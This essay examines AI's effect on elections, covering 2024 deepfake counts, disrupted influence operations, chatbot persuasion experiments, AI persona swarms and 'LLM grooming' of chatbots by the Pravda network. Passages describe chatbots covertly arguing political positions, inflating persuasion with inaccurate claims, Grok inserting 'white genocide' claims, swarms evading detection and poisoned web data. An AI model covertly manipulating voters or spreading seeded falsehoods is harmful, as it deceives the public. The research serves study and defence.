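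The predictions became more dramatic before 2024, when countries with nearly half the world's people held elections. One commentator warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". The World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change how people vote, according to an essay by Calvet-Bademunt for the think tank The Future of Free Speech.

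Official American warnings were milder and have proved more accurate. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency expected AI to amplify existing risks to election infrastructure but probably not to create new ones. In September 2024 the intelligence agencies said that AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionised them. The 2023 forecast by OpenAI and the two universities also looks sound, because it mostly concerned costs, while the predictions that failed were about outcomes.

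### What researchers counted in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections. For each case, they judged whether someone had meant to deceive, and if so, they estimated what the fake would have cost to make without AI.

"We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes" found no intent to deceive in 39 of its cases. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned one to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid government reprisals. In the other 39, which included four financial scams, a Photoshop expert or voice actor could have made something similar for no more than a few hundred dollars. One of the best-known fakes was a recorded phone call that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. It reached up to 20,000 people,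 but a human impressionist could have made the same recording.

The cost estimate is good evidence that individual fakes did not need AI. It is weaker evidence about volume, since 10,000 fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million. A database of known cases is also likely to miss mass-produced text, because it looks like any other text. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many entries may be missing, though a similar German Marshall Fund list that started a few months earlier had only 133 entries.

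Other researchers took a defined pile of material and counted how much of it involved AI. Simon and Altay collected several of these counts.

| What researchers or companies checked | Share that involved AI |
|---|---|
| 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India | About 1% |
| Known misinformation about the US election | About 6% |
| Content that professional fact-checkers examined in Bangladesh | 1.9% (deepfakes only) |
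| Misinformation that fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms worldwide | Under 1% |
| 1,695 fact-checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed 16 viral AI fakes in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. It found no evidence that they meaningfully affected the results, though some stirred up hatred of politicians or confused people about what was real.

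The counts used different methods but produced similar results, so AI probably made up a small part of the misinformation that people noticed in 2024. But all of them undercount AI-written text, which checkers can't reliably recognise. Most depend on what fact-checkers chose to examine. They also give every item equal weight, so a video watched by ten million people counts the same as one watched by a thousand.

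Simon and Altay argue more broadly that people look for misinformation that suits what they already think. Someone who wants to believe that an election was stolen will accept an old photograph with a false caption, so a better fake makes little difference. In the US, crude tricks such as misleading edits and pictures shown out of context were about seven times as common as AI fakes.

One fake looked as if it might have affected an election result. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election, an audio clip spread in which the leading pro-European candidate seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party lost. Researchers who studied the case thought it too simple to attribute the loss to the clip, and pointed to distrust of institutions and existing support for his pro-Russian opponent. They may well be right, but nobody can know how the election would have gone without the clip.

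An influence campaign did help overturn an election in Romania, though not mainly through AI. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the first-round winner, Călin Georgescu. An annulled election belongs in Category Six. The agencies' declassified papers focused on how the campaign spread its content, through networks of accounts and paid influencers. Nobody established how many votes the campaign changed.

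### Why "no detected effect" proves little

A small effect on voters would be almost impossible to see. Suppose that a fake persuades 0.5% of voters to switch sides. That moves the gap between two candidates by a full percentage point, more than Donald Trump's winning margin in Wisconsin in 2024. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift by comparing polls from before and after, with the usual standard of significance, pollsters would need a sample in each poll of about

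$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2.8^2}{0.005^2} \approx 157{,}000$$

people. A typical poll has about 1,000. Even a poll of the right size would show only that opinion had moved, and something else in the news could have moved it.

Researchers could measure the effects of fakes better by comparing people who saw one with similar people who did not, but platforms hold most of the data on who saw what. Zeve Sanderson, in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, describes researchers as "still working in the dark". Simon and Altay accept much of this. They think the evidence rules out strong effects in 2024, because those would have left clearer traces, but it does not rule out subtle ones.

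The case for small effects rests partly on older research. Ordinary political advertising changes few votes, and one eight-month campaign aimed at two million persuadable Americans had only small effects on turnout. These findings are a good reason to expect little from an AI-made advert that people scroll past, but they tell us less about a chatbot that argues with a voter for ten minutes, which experiments have tested separately.

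### Campaigns that AI companies caught

AI companies can see who uses their models to write propaganda, and OpenAI publishes estimates of how far it spreads. In May 2024, OpenAI reported five influence operations from China, Iran, Israel and Russia. None scored above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Until October 2026, most later operations scored no higher.

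| Operation | What OpenAI could measure | Category |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop News" (2025 update) | 172 followers on its main X account; about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos | Three in 2024 |
| "Focus Lens News" | 17,000 followers on an X account that someone had probably hijacked | Low Two |
| "Tech and Tariffs" (2026) | Little or no engagement with most posts | One |
| "Bogus Bylines" (October 2026) | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, with few reactions | Four |
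| "Dark Clark" (October 2026) | Fact-checks and official denials in Latin America | Five |

View counts can easily mislead. The Stop News videos drew a quarter of a million views, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports no sign that anyone had shared them or that any news outlet had cited them. OpenAI had originally placed Stop News in Category Three largely because the operation appeared to have "information partnerships" with other organisations.

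The Tech and Tariffs campaign, which came from China, falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It overlapped with efforts to turn Americans against new data centres. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found that the campaign had not spread meaningfully but still called the targeting significant. OpenAI wants the data centres built, so it has an interest in presenting such campaigns as significant, though it did disclose the limited spread.

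The two campaigns from October 2026 are the best evidence that the earlier failures may not last. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* and its other reports had mostly described operators whose posts reached almost no one. In the Iranian campaign, operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and pitch articles under their names, mostly about the war between the US and Iran, to real small and medium-sized news sites, which published them. Simon and Altay had argued in 2025 that AI can improve a message but can hardly make its source look more trustworthy. The Iranian operators got around that limit by using AI to place articles in outlets that already had readers and a reputation.

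Yet *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles drew few comments or shares. The campaign scored Four because it got into the media, which shows that the scale is only loosely tied to effect.

The operators of the Russian campaign ran a fake think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center, whose supposed head was an AI-made persona called Mia Clark. They mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, but they also meddled in the politics of Argentina and Bolivia. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, they released a fake recording in which a water company employee said that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it, which shows that the story reached officials but is weaker evidence that the public believed it.

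AI's contribution is also uncertain. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre hired local people, who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians, and that much of what it published was their own research. Soviet intelligence ran front organisations in much the same way. The operators used ChatGPT for fake leaked documents, but also for office work such as internal reports on staff wages. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns and to plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. Counts of fake videos don't capture these uses, which save propagandists time.

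The clearest evidence of how AI affects propaganda production comes from a study of one Russia-linked website. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's output before and after it adopted AI tools. With the tools, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones. The study does not show that more people read the site.

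As with hacking, company reports miss anyone who uses an open-weight model or a competitor's product. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (August 2025) described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that seemed to be using AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, warned of a speed and scale "that we've never seen before". The documents and his warning concern what operators can produce and deliver, and don't show how many people they persuaded. Several US government offices that tracked foreign influence have also closed, leaving fewer people to look for these operations.

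### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin on Facebook showed candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with about 63% of the vote, a lead so large that she would have won even if the video had worked on thousands of people. In *Countdown to the Midterms*, Linzer and Harper (2025) warned against mistaking the absence of a catastrophe in 2024 for stability.

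AI was much more visible in the US midterms of November 2026, mainly because candidates and their allies used it openly. No federal law regulates AI in political campaigns. Dale Leal (2026) reported in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that people tracking the campaign had identified more than 200 AI-made advertisements by late October. Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, described AI-made scenes that included defaced Bibles, upscale dinners and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

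Chris Walker (2026) reports in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that campaigns spent more than $137 million on AI-made advertisements, the vast majority from Republicans, who showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. If that total covers roughly the same 200 advertisements, the average is nearly $700,000 each. Making a short AI video costs a tiny fraction of that, so most of the money was presumably spent on showing the advertisements. For comparison, the 2024 US election cycle cost more than $15 billion.

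Democrats won both houses of Congress and did better than the polls had predicted. The results alone can't show whether the advertisements won Republicans some votes in a bad year, put voters off, or did nothing, but they did not save the party's majorities. Simon and Altay had suggested that if AI swayed large numbers of voters, the results would differ from the polls. In 2026 they did, but the difference favoured the party that had used AI less, so a polling error is a poor test of AI's influence. Nobody has yet shown that an AI-made advertisement or fake changed the result of any race.

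False claims about the vote itself followed an older pattern. *After the Vote*, a report by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, describes thousands of accounts spreading rumours of fraud on election day. Many of the rumours began with real power cuts and faulty machines, which people took as proof of a plot. Others began with real vote counts that people called statistically impossible. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results. He later shared posts that cast doubt on the voting machines, but they got little attention. His statement about accepting the results seems to have done more to calm the rumours than any detection tool, which supports Simon and Altay's view that powerful people matter more than AI.

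The AI material documented in the midterms was mostly advertising that domestic campaigns paid for, whereas the original warnings were mostly about hidden operators flooding voters with fakes. Campaign advertising is not an influence operation in the usual sense, even when it shows an opponent doing something that never happened.

### Can voters still believe what they see?

People who accept that AI has not swung elections often argue that it does slower damage, by making voters doubt everything. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Josephine Walker, 2026) reports that experts made this argument again in 2026, after a deepfake appeared in the Texas contest between Ken Paxton and James Talarico. In a small German experiment cited by Simon and Altay, people who had seen deepfakes rated all kinds of media as less credible, even after the researchers told them the videos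 were fake. They also became less confident that they could tell real from fake. The experiment measured reactions to a few videos, so it can't show whether trust falls over years.

Simon and Altay doubt that AI will cause general disbelief, because trust in news also depends on other factors, such as party loyalty and habit. They expect people to rely more on sources they already trust. But they cite a review, co-written by Altay, of studies with more than 194,000 participants, which found that people spot false news well and are too sceptical of true news. If people usually err by doubting true news, more suspicion would make that worse.

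Politicians can exploit this doubt by dismissing real evidence as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024 Trump claimed that a photograph of a large crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was an AI fake. Thousands of people had been there and journalists had taken their own pictures, as the Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out, so the claim was easy to disprove. It would be harder to disprove a politician's claim that a private recording was fake if there were no other witnesses.

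Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether politicians can keep support by calling real scandals fake. In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, they showed people reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. Politicians who called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it did not reduce people's general trust in the media.

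These experiments are the best tests of the liar's dividend so far, but they are only partly about AI. Politicians could cry "fake news" long before deepfakes existed, so the experiments show that denial can work, but not how much AI helps. They also predate the spread of convincing AI video. If voters used to trust video because it was hard to fake, they may already be more willing to believe a politician who denies a real one.

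Checking a suspicious clip with a chatbot is unlikely to help. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, ran between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, including their own. A chatbot may also wrongly label a real recording as fake, and a politician who wants to deny the recording could quote that answer.

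## Can AI change minds better than older propaganda?

AI can change minds better than older propaganda when people are willing to argue with it. In experiments with paid participants since 2024, chatbots have moved political opinions further than campaign advertisements usually do and further than champion debaters did in the same kind of text chat. But when researchers let people use a chatbot much as they liked for eight weeks, its hidden political arguments had very little effect.

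The AI fakes that circulated in 2024 were mostly things to watch or read, whereas a chatbot can answer objections for as long as someone keeps typing. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reports that in early experiments with written messages, text from GPT-3 raised support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2–4%, and that language models could write persuasive text only "at a roughly human level".

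### The largest experiment

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest test so far, run with AISI. In it, 76,977 British adults each chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted about nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

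In an average set-up, the chatbot raised agreement by 9.4 points compared with the control group. This is the average change in agreement, not the share of people who changed sides. Almost everyone may have agreed slightly more, or a few people may have changed their minds completely.

The researchers varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra points of agreement |
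|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Post-training is the stage in which developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from general text. For the second row, the researchers trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could therefore get much of the effect without access to a leading company's best model.

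Tailoring did little, although it has worried people since Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data to target political advertisements. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It found no clear gain from interaction either, but in the larger study chatbots were 41–52% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The message alone still moved people by about seven points, and the conversation added only about three.

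The chatbots persuaded mainly by making many factual claims, and the set-ups that produced the most claims tended to be less accurate. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were rated accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the figure was 78% under other instructions but 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. Telling another model to invent information did not make it more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they started out opposed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

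A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original effect.

### Voters in three countries

In a study published in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a candidate before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. In the United States, 2,306 people took part. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. The larger shift was about four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020.

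Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Americans probably moved less because they already had firm opinions of Trump and Harris. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in 25 US respondents and one in ten in Canada and Poland reported changing how they intended to vote, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

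Facts mattered here too, since the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later, and they put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) adds that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. A real propagandist would usually hide that intent.

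### Chatbots against human persuaders

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared a chatbot with campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds, and made sure that people watched the videos. With 5,267 participants and three issues, they found no consistent evidence that the chatbot persuaded people more than the videos did. At least part of the chatbot's advantage over ordinary advertisements, which people can scroll past, may therefore come from having someone's full attention.

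The chatbot in that study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is now several generations old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against debaters with a strong incentive to win. They included four world champions, who chose the issues, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
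|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching on the AI's methods | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI won mainly by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words long and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. We should therefore be careful about extending the result beyond text chats. Canvassers normally meet people face to face, where the speed of speech limits how much anyone can say.

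Participants also had trouble spotting falsehoods. They were hardly more likely to say their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect.

### Getting people to act

A political campaign also needs its supporters to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026). A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

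The set-ups that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Studies that measure only opinions could therefore miss AI's ability to mobilise supporters, which matters in elections where turnout is low. But voting takes more effort than spending a minute signing a petition at the end of a survey.

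### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Participants in all these experiments were paid to have a conversation about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, the chatbot began to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used a normal chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

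The hidden arguments shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about one percentage point, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. The single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

The main obstacle was that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw an argument, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Among people who did see an argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. A passing remark about basic income in an answer about household budgeting persuades much less than a sustained debate.

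Users exposed to the hidden campaign also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, but it doesn't set an upper limit on how persuasive a chatbot can be. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot cautious instructions and no special training in persuasion. But they also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views, so a campaign about abortion or immigration would probably do worse.

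### From the laboratory to the ballot box

To estimate votes from a laboratory result, we need to know how many people have the conversation and how long its effect lasts. Suppose a million people will vote, and half of them support a candidate's opponent. The candidate's chatbot wins over

$$V = N \times e \times s \times d$$

voters, where *N* is the opponent's 500,000 supporters, *e* is the share of them who have a full conversation with the chatbot, *s* is the share of those who switch, and *d* is the share of switchers who have not drifted back by election day.

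The example uses 4% for *s*, from Rand's figure of one in 25 for the US. This may be too high, because people reported their intentions just after a chat. For a conversation a month before the vote, *d* is one-third, which assumes that people who switched drift back as fast as average opinions did. The figures for exposure (2%) and for the strength of the rival's chatbot are invented.

| Assumptions, each added to those above | Votes switched | Change in the gap between candidates |
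|---|---|---|
| All the opponent's supporters have the conversation on the eve of the vote | 20,000 | 4 points |
| They have it a month earlier | 6,667 | 1.3 points |
| Only 2% of them have it | 133 | 0.03 points |
| A rival's chatbot wins back half as many | 67 (net) | 0.01 points |

Low exposure reduces the effect far more than fading does, to a fiftieth rather than a third. Overturning a lead of 10,000 votes would take about 125,000 conversations on the eve of the vote, or 375,000 a month earlier. With the one-in-ten figure from Canada and Poland, 50,000 on the eve would be enough, but a tenth of the opponent's supporters would still have to choose to debate an AI.

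DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that a chatbot persuades people less when they see it as politically biased, so a party would have good reason to call an opponent's chatbot partisan.

A company that secretly steered a popular chatbot would have a different advantage, an existing audience. Suppose 40% of the opponent's supporters use the chatbot and it shifts 1% of them, the effect estimated in the eight-week trial. That estimate already allows for the many users who never see an argument. The company would switch 2,000 votes and change the gap by 0.4 points, far more than the campaign that reached 2% of voters with a much more persuasive conversation. The true effect could be zero or 3.7%, and the latter would change the gap by about 1.5 points.

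### Networks of AI personas

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Science published in early 2026, argues that propagandists could avoid the need for volunteers by sending AI agents into communities where people already talk. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

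These agents would create the appearance that many people agree. Readers often treat agreement among strangers as evidence, and this is reasonable if the strangers are independent. Suppose each stranger is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and a reader starts with no opinion. If five independent strangers give the same answer, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} \approx 88\%$$

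If one person controls all five accounts, their agreement is no more reliable than a single opinion, or 60%, and it isn't evidence at all if that person doesn't care what is true.

Older networks of automated accounts often posted the same text at the same time, which helped platforms find them. AI agents can vary their wording, post at irregular hours and test which messages work. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to monitor continuously for unlikely patterns of coordination, with public audits, instead of judging whether each post is true. They admit that genuine grassroots movements can also look coordinated, and that platforms may earn money from fake accounts' activity.

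The technical parts of this threat are plausible, but its effect on voters has only been predicted. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) describes memory, planning and consistent personas as already emerging, but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from sets of fake personas that people direct. The Iranian and Russian operations that OpenAI caught in 2026 fit the second description better.

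The laboratory results also don't reliably show how persuasive swarms of AI personas would be. Chatbots changed minds through long replies full of claims, whereas a persona in a comment thread might write two sentences. Experiments would have to test whether agreement among fake personas changes people's opinions, and whether it still does when real people in the thread disagree.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They attribute the lack of effect partly to the limits of human labour, which AI could remove. But if the main limit is people's attention, as Simon and Altay argue, producing more content would not help propagandists much.

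### Writing propaganda for chatbots to repeat

Propagandists can also try to influence chatbots they don't control by filling the web with false text. A chatbot may absorb the text in training or find it when it searches the web. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

The best-known suspect is the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of websites. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The Decoder reported that one of the network's sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that people were not the main audience. In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in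 33% of answers.

A month later, academic researchers got a very different result. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in a Harvard journal on misinformation, describes their audit of four chatbots.

| | NewsGuard | Academic audit |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories | 13 questions, 5 of them from NewsGuard |
| Answers that repeated false claims | 33% | 5% (21 of 416) |

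The academics complained that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones to get past safety filters, and had mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In their own audit, 8% of answers cited Pravda sites, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. Almost all of those citations came from narrow questions about details that reliable outlets had not covered, which the academics call "data voids". If the Pravda network had corrupted the chatbots more generally, its sites should have appeared in answers to broader questions too.

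This is good evidence that the problem was narrow, though the audit covered only 13 English questions on one day. It is weaker evidence against deliberate seeding, because a lack of reliable coverage explains where seeding works but not who planted the text. A propagandist can also create the gap by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Lawfare describes how false stories exploit such gaps, known as data voids, once fringe sites have repeated them widely.

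NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports failure rates of 18% in August 2024 and 35% a year later in the company's wider audits of false news claims. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% in January 2026. The audits use questions about known falsehoods, so they don't measure how often ordinary users get false answers.

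A fairer test compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use. The American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard did this in July 2026 with 30 questions based on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Search engines left a story unchallenged more often, and their first page sometimes offered only false accounts. For these questions, someone who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would have been slightly safer. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both.

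Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. He and others have found that fact-checks in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers. Publishing accurate accounts of obscure stories may therefore do more good than trying to remove millions of false articles.

### Does the 2024 record still hold?

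The 2024 elections are still a reasonable guide to what fakes and hidden nudges can do, but not to what happens when voters ask a chatbot for advice, because few people did so that year. Such requests are still a tiny share of chatbot use. In the last week of September 2026, elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

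More than a billion people now use AI, so even a rare type of request can add up to a large number. If a billion people each had one conversation a week and asked for voting advice as often as Americans do, chatbots would receive 100,000 such requests a week. These requests would be spread over many countries, so they would rarely be enough to decide an election, especially if different chatbots gave different advice.

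Control over the chatbots is also more concentrated than control over the fakes of 2024, which came from many separate sources. One company can push all its users in the same direction by changing its chatbot's answers. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was easy to notice, but a subtler change would be harder for any one user to spot. Outside auditors could look for such changes by asking the same questions every week and comparing the answers.

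The 2024 record will become less useful as people grow used to discussing politics with AI. If requests for voting advice rose from 0.01% of conversations to 1%, chatbots would have a hundred times as many chances to influence a vote, even if they became no more persuasive.

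## Why might AI threats be exaggerated, and how strong is that case?

Several groups that warn about AI benefit when people believe them, and an earlier alarm about "cyber war" went well beyond the evidence. These are good reasons to check AI warnings closely, but not to assume they are false, because forecasters have also guessed too low.

Political scientists call the exaggeration of threats "threat inflation". *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (Brito and Watkins, 2011) quotes a standard definition of the term as an attempt by elites to create more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". A forecaster who honestly overestimates a threat is not inflating it under that definition.

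### Who gains from alarm

When an AI company calls its model dangerous, it also tells customers that the model is powerful. The strongest evidence of exaggeration would be an internal risk estimate lower than the one the company gave the public, and critics haven't produced one. Some warnings do go further than the company's published data, which is weaker evidence. Anthropic, for example, withheld figures that could have settled much of the Mythos dispute.

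In late August 2026, more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*). Ciaran Martin, who used to run the NCSC, mocked the letter in *Welcome to FUD-tier AI!* (2026). FUD stands for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", an old term for selling things by scaring people. Martin noted that OpenAI had just published another report on how its own agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The joke is fair, but the hack also counts against the idea that companies invent the danger, since few would choose that kind of publicity.

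Agencies that warn about AI threats can gain money and powers, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. If they were doing so, we would expect their estimates to rise before budget decisions and stay high when the evidence weakens. The British government promised £220 million for AISI and a biosecurity laboratory in October 2026, after months of official warnings. But a government would also spend more if the threat were real, so the timing is weak evidence of exaggeration. Other facts fit this explanation poorly. The NCSC disclosed a 61% fall in the most serious incidents in the same annual review that contained its new warnings, and the American testing centre still has only $10 million a year.

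Security vendors can gain sales when customers fear AI attacks, so their counts of such attacks might be higher than independent ones. This is a reason to be suspicious of CrowdStrike's count of attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries", which can rise even if the total number of attacks doesn't. But vendors don't all play up the threat. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, asked executives at security companies about a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Those from Expel and iVerify were dismissive, while those from Doppel and Ivanti thought that swarms of AI agents could do serious damage. Vendors can also have a commercial reason to play down the threat, since a firm that sells conventional products benefits if customers believe those products will cope.

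Readers can check press reports for exaggeration by comparing headlines with the statements beneath them. ABC said Britain "will face" attacks that the NCSC had called highly likely, which is a small exaggeration. Senator Warner's story about classified systems is a larger one. But reporters also correct each other. Within a week of Amodei's warning, Sabin and Johnson (2026) published experts' objections to it in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*.

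Secrecy makes exaggeration harder to correct, because outsiders can't check officials' claims against secret evidence until it is released. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Bush administration said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium, although experts at the Department of Energy had concluded that the tubes were unsuitable. Anonymous officials gave the story to *The New York Times*, and Vice President Cheney then cited the newspaper on television. Files opened later showed that the evidence was weaker than officials had implied. The equivalent files on AI are still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the hidden evidence is stronger or weaker than the public evidence.

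### The cyber war precedent

Brito and Watkins discussed Iraq because they saw the same pattern in warnings about cyberattacks. In 2008 a commission set up by CSIS, the think tank that later studied AI-assisted attacks, said that America was losing a hidden battle in cyberspace. As evidence, it said outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. A department official later put the number at 360 million. A probe is like trying a door handle, and any amateur can automate it, so neither figure measures how many attacks were serious or succeeded.

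In their bestseller *Cyber War* (2010), Richard Clarke, a former White House adviser, and Robert Knake described derailed trains, colliding airliners, clouds of chlorine and several thousand deaths, and wrote that several countries could do this "today, in fifteen minutes". Most of the evidence that readers could check concerned denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with requests until it stops working. These had taken sites offline in Estonia, Georgia and the United States, but they can't derail a train. Clarke and Knake also linked two blackouts to malicious software or hackers. Official investigators found that malicious software had not contributed to one, and blamed the other on soot and dust on power-line insulators.

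Clarke and Knake suggested that better evidence was missing because Russia was probably saving its best cyber weapons for a real conflict. No number of years without a major attack could disprove this explanation.

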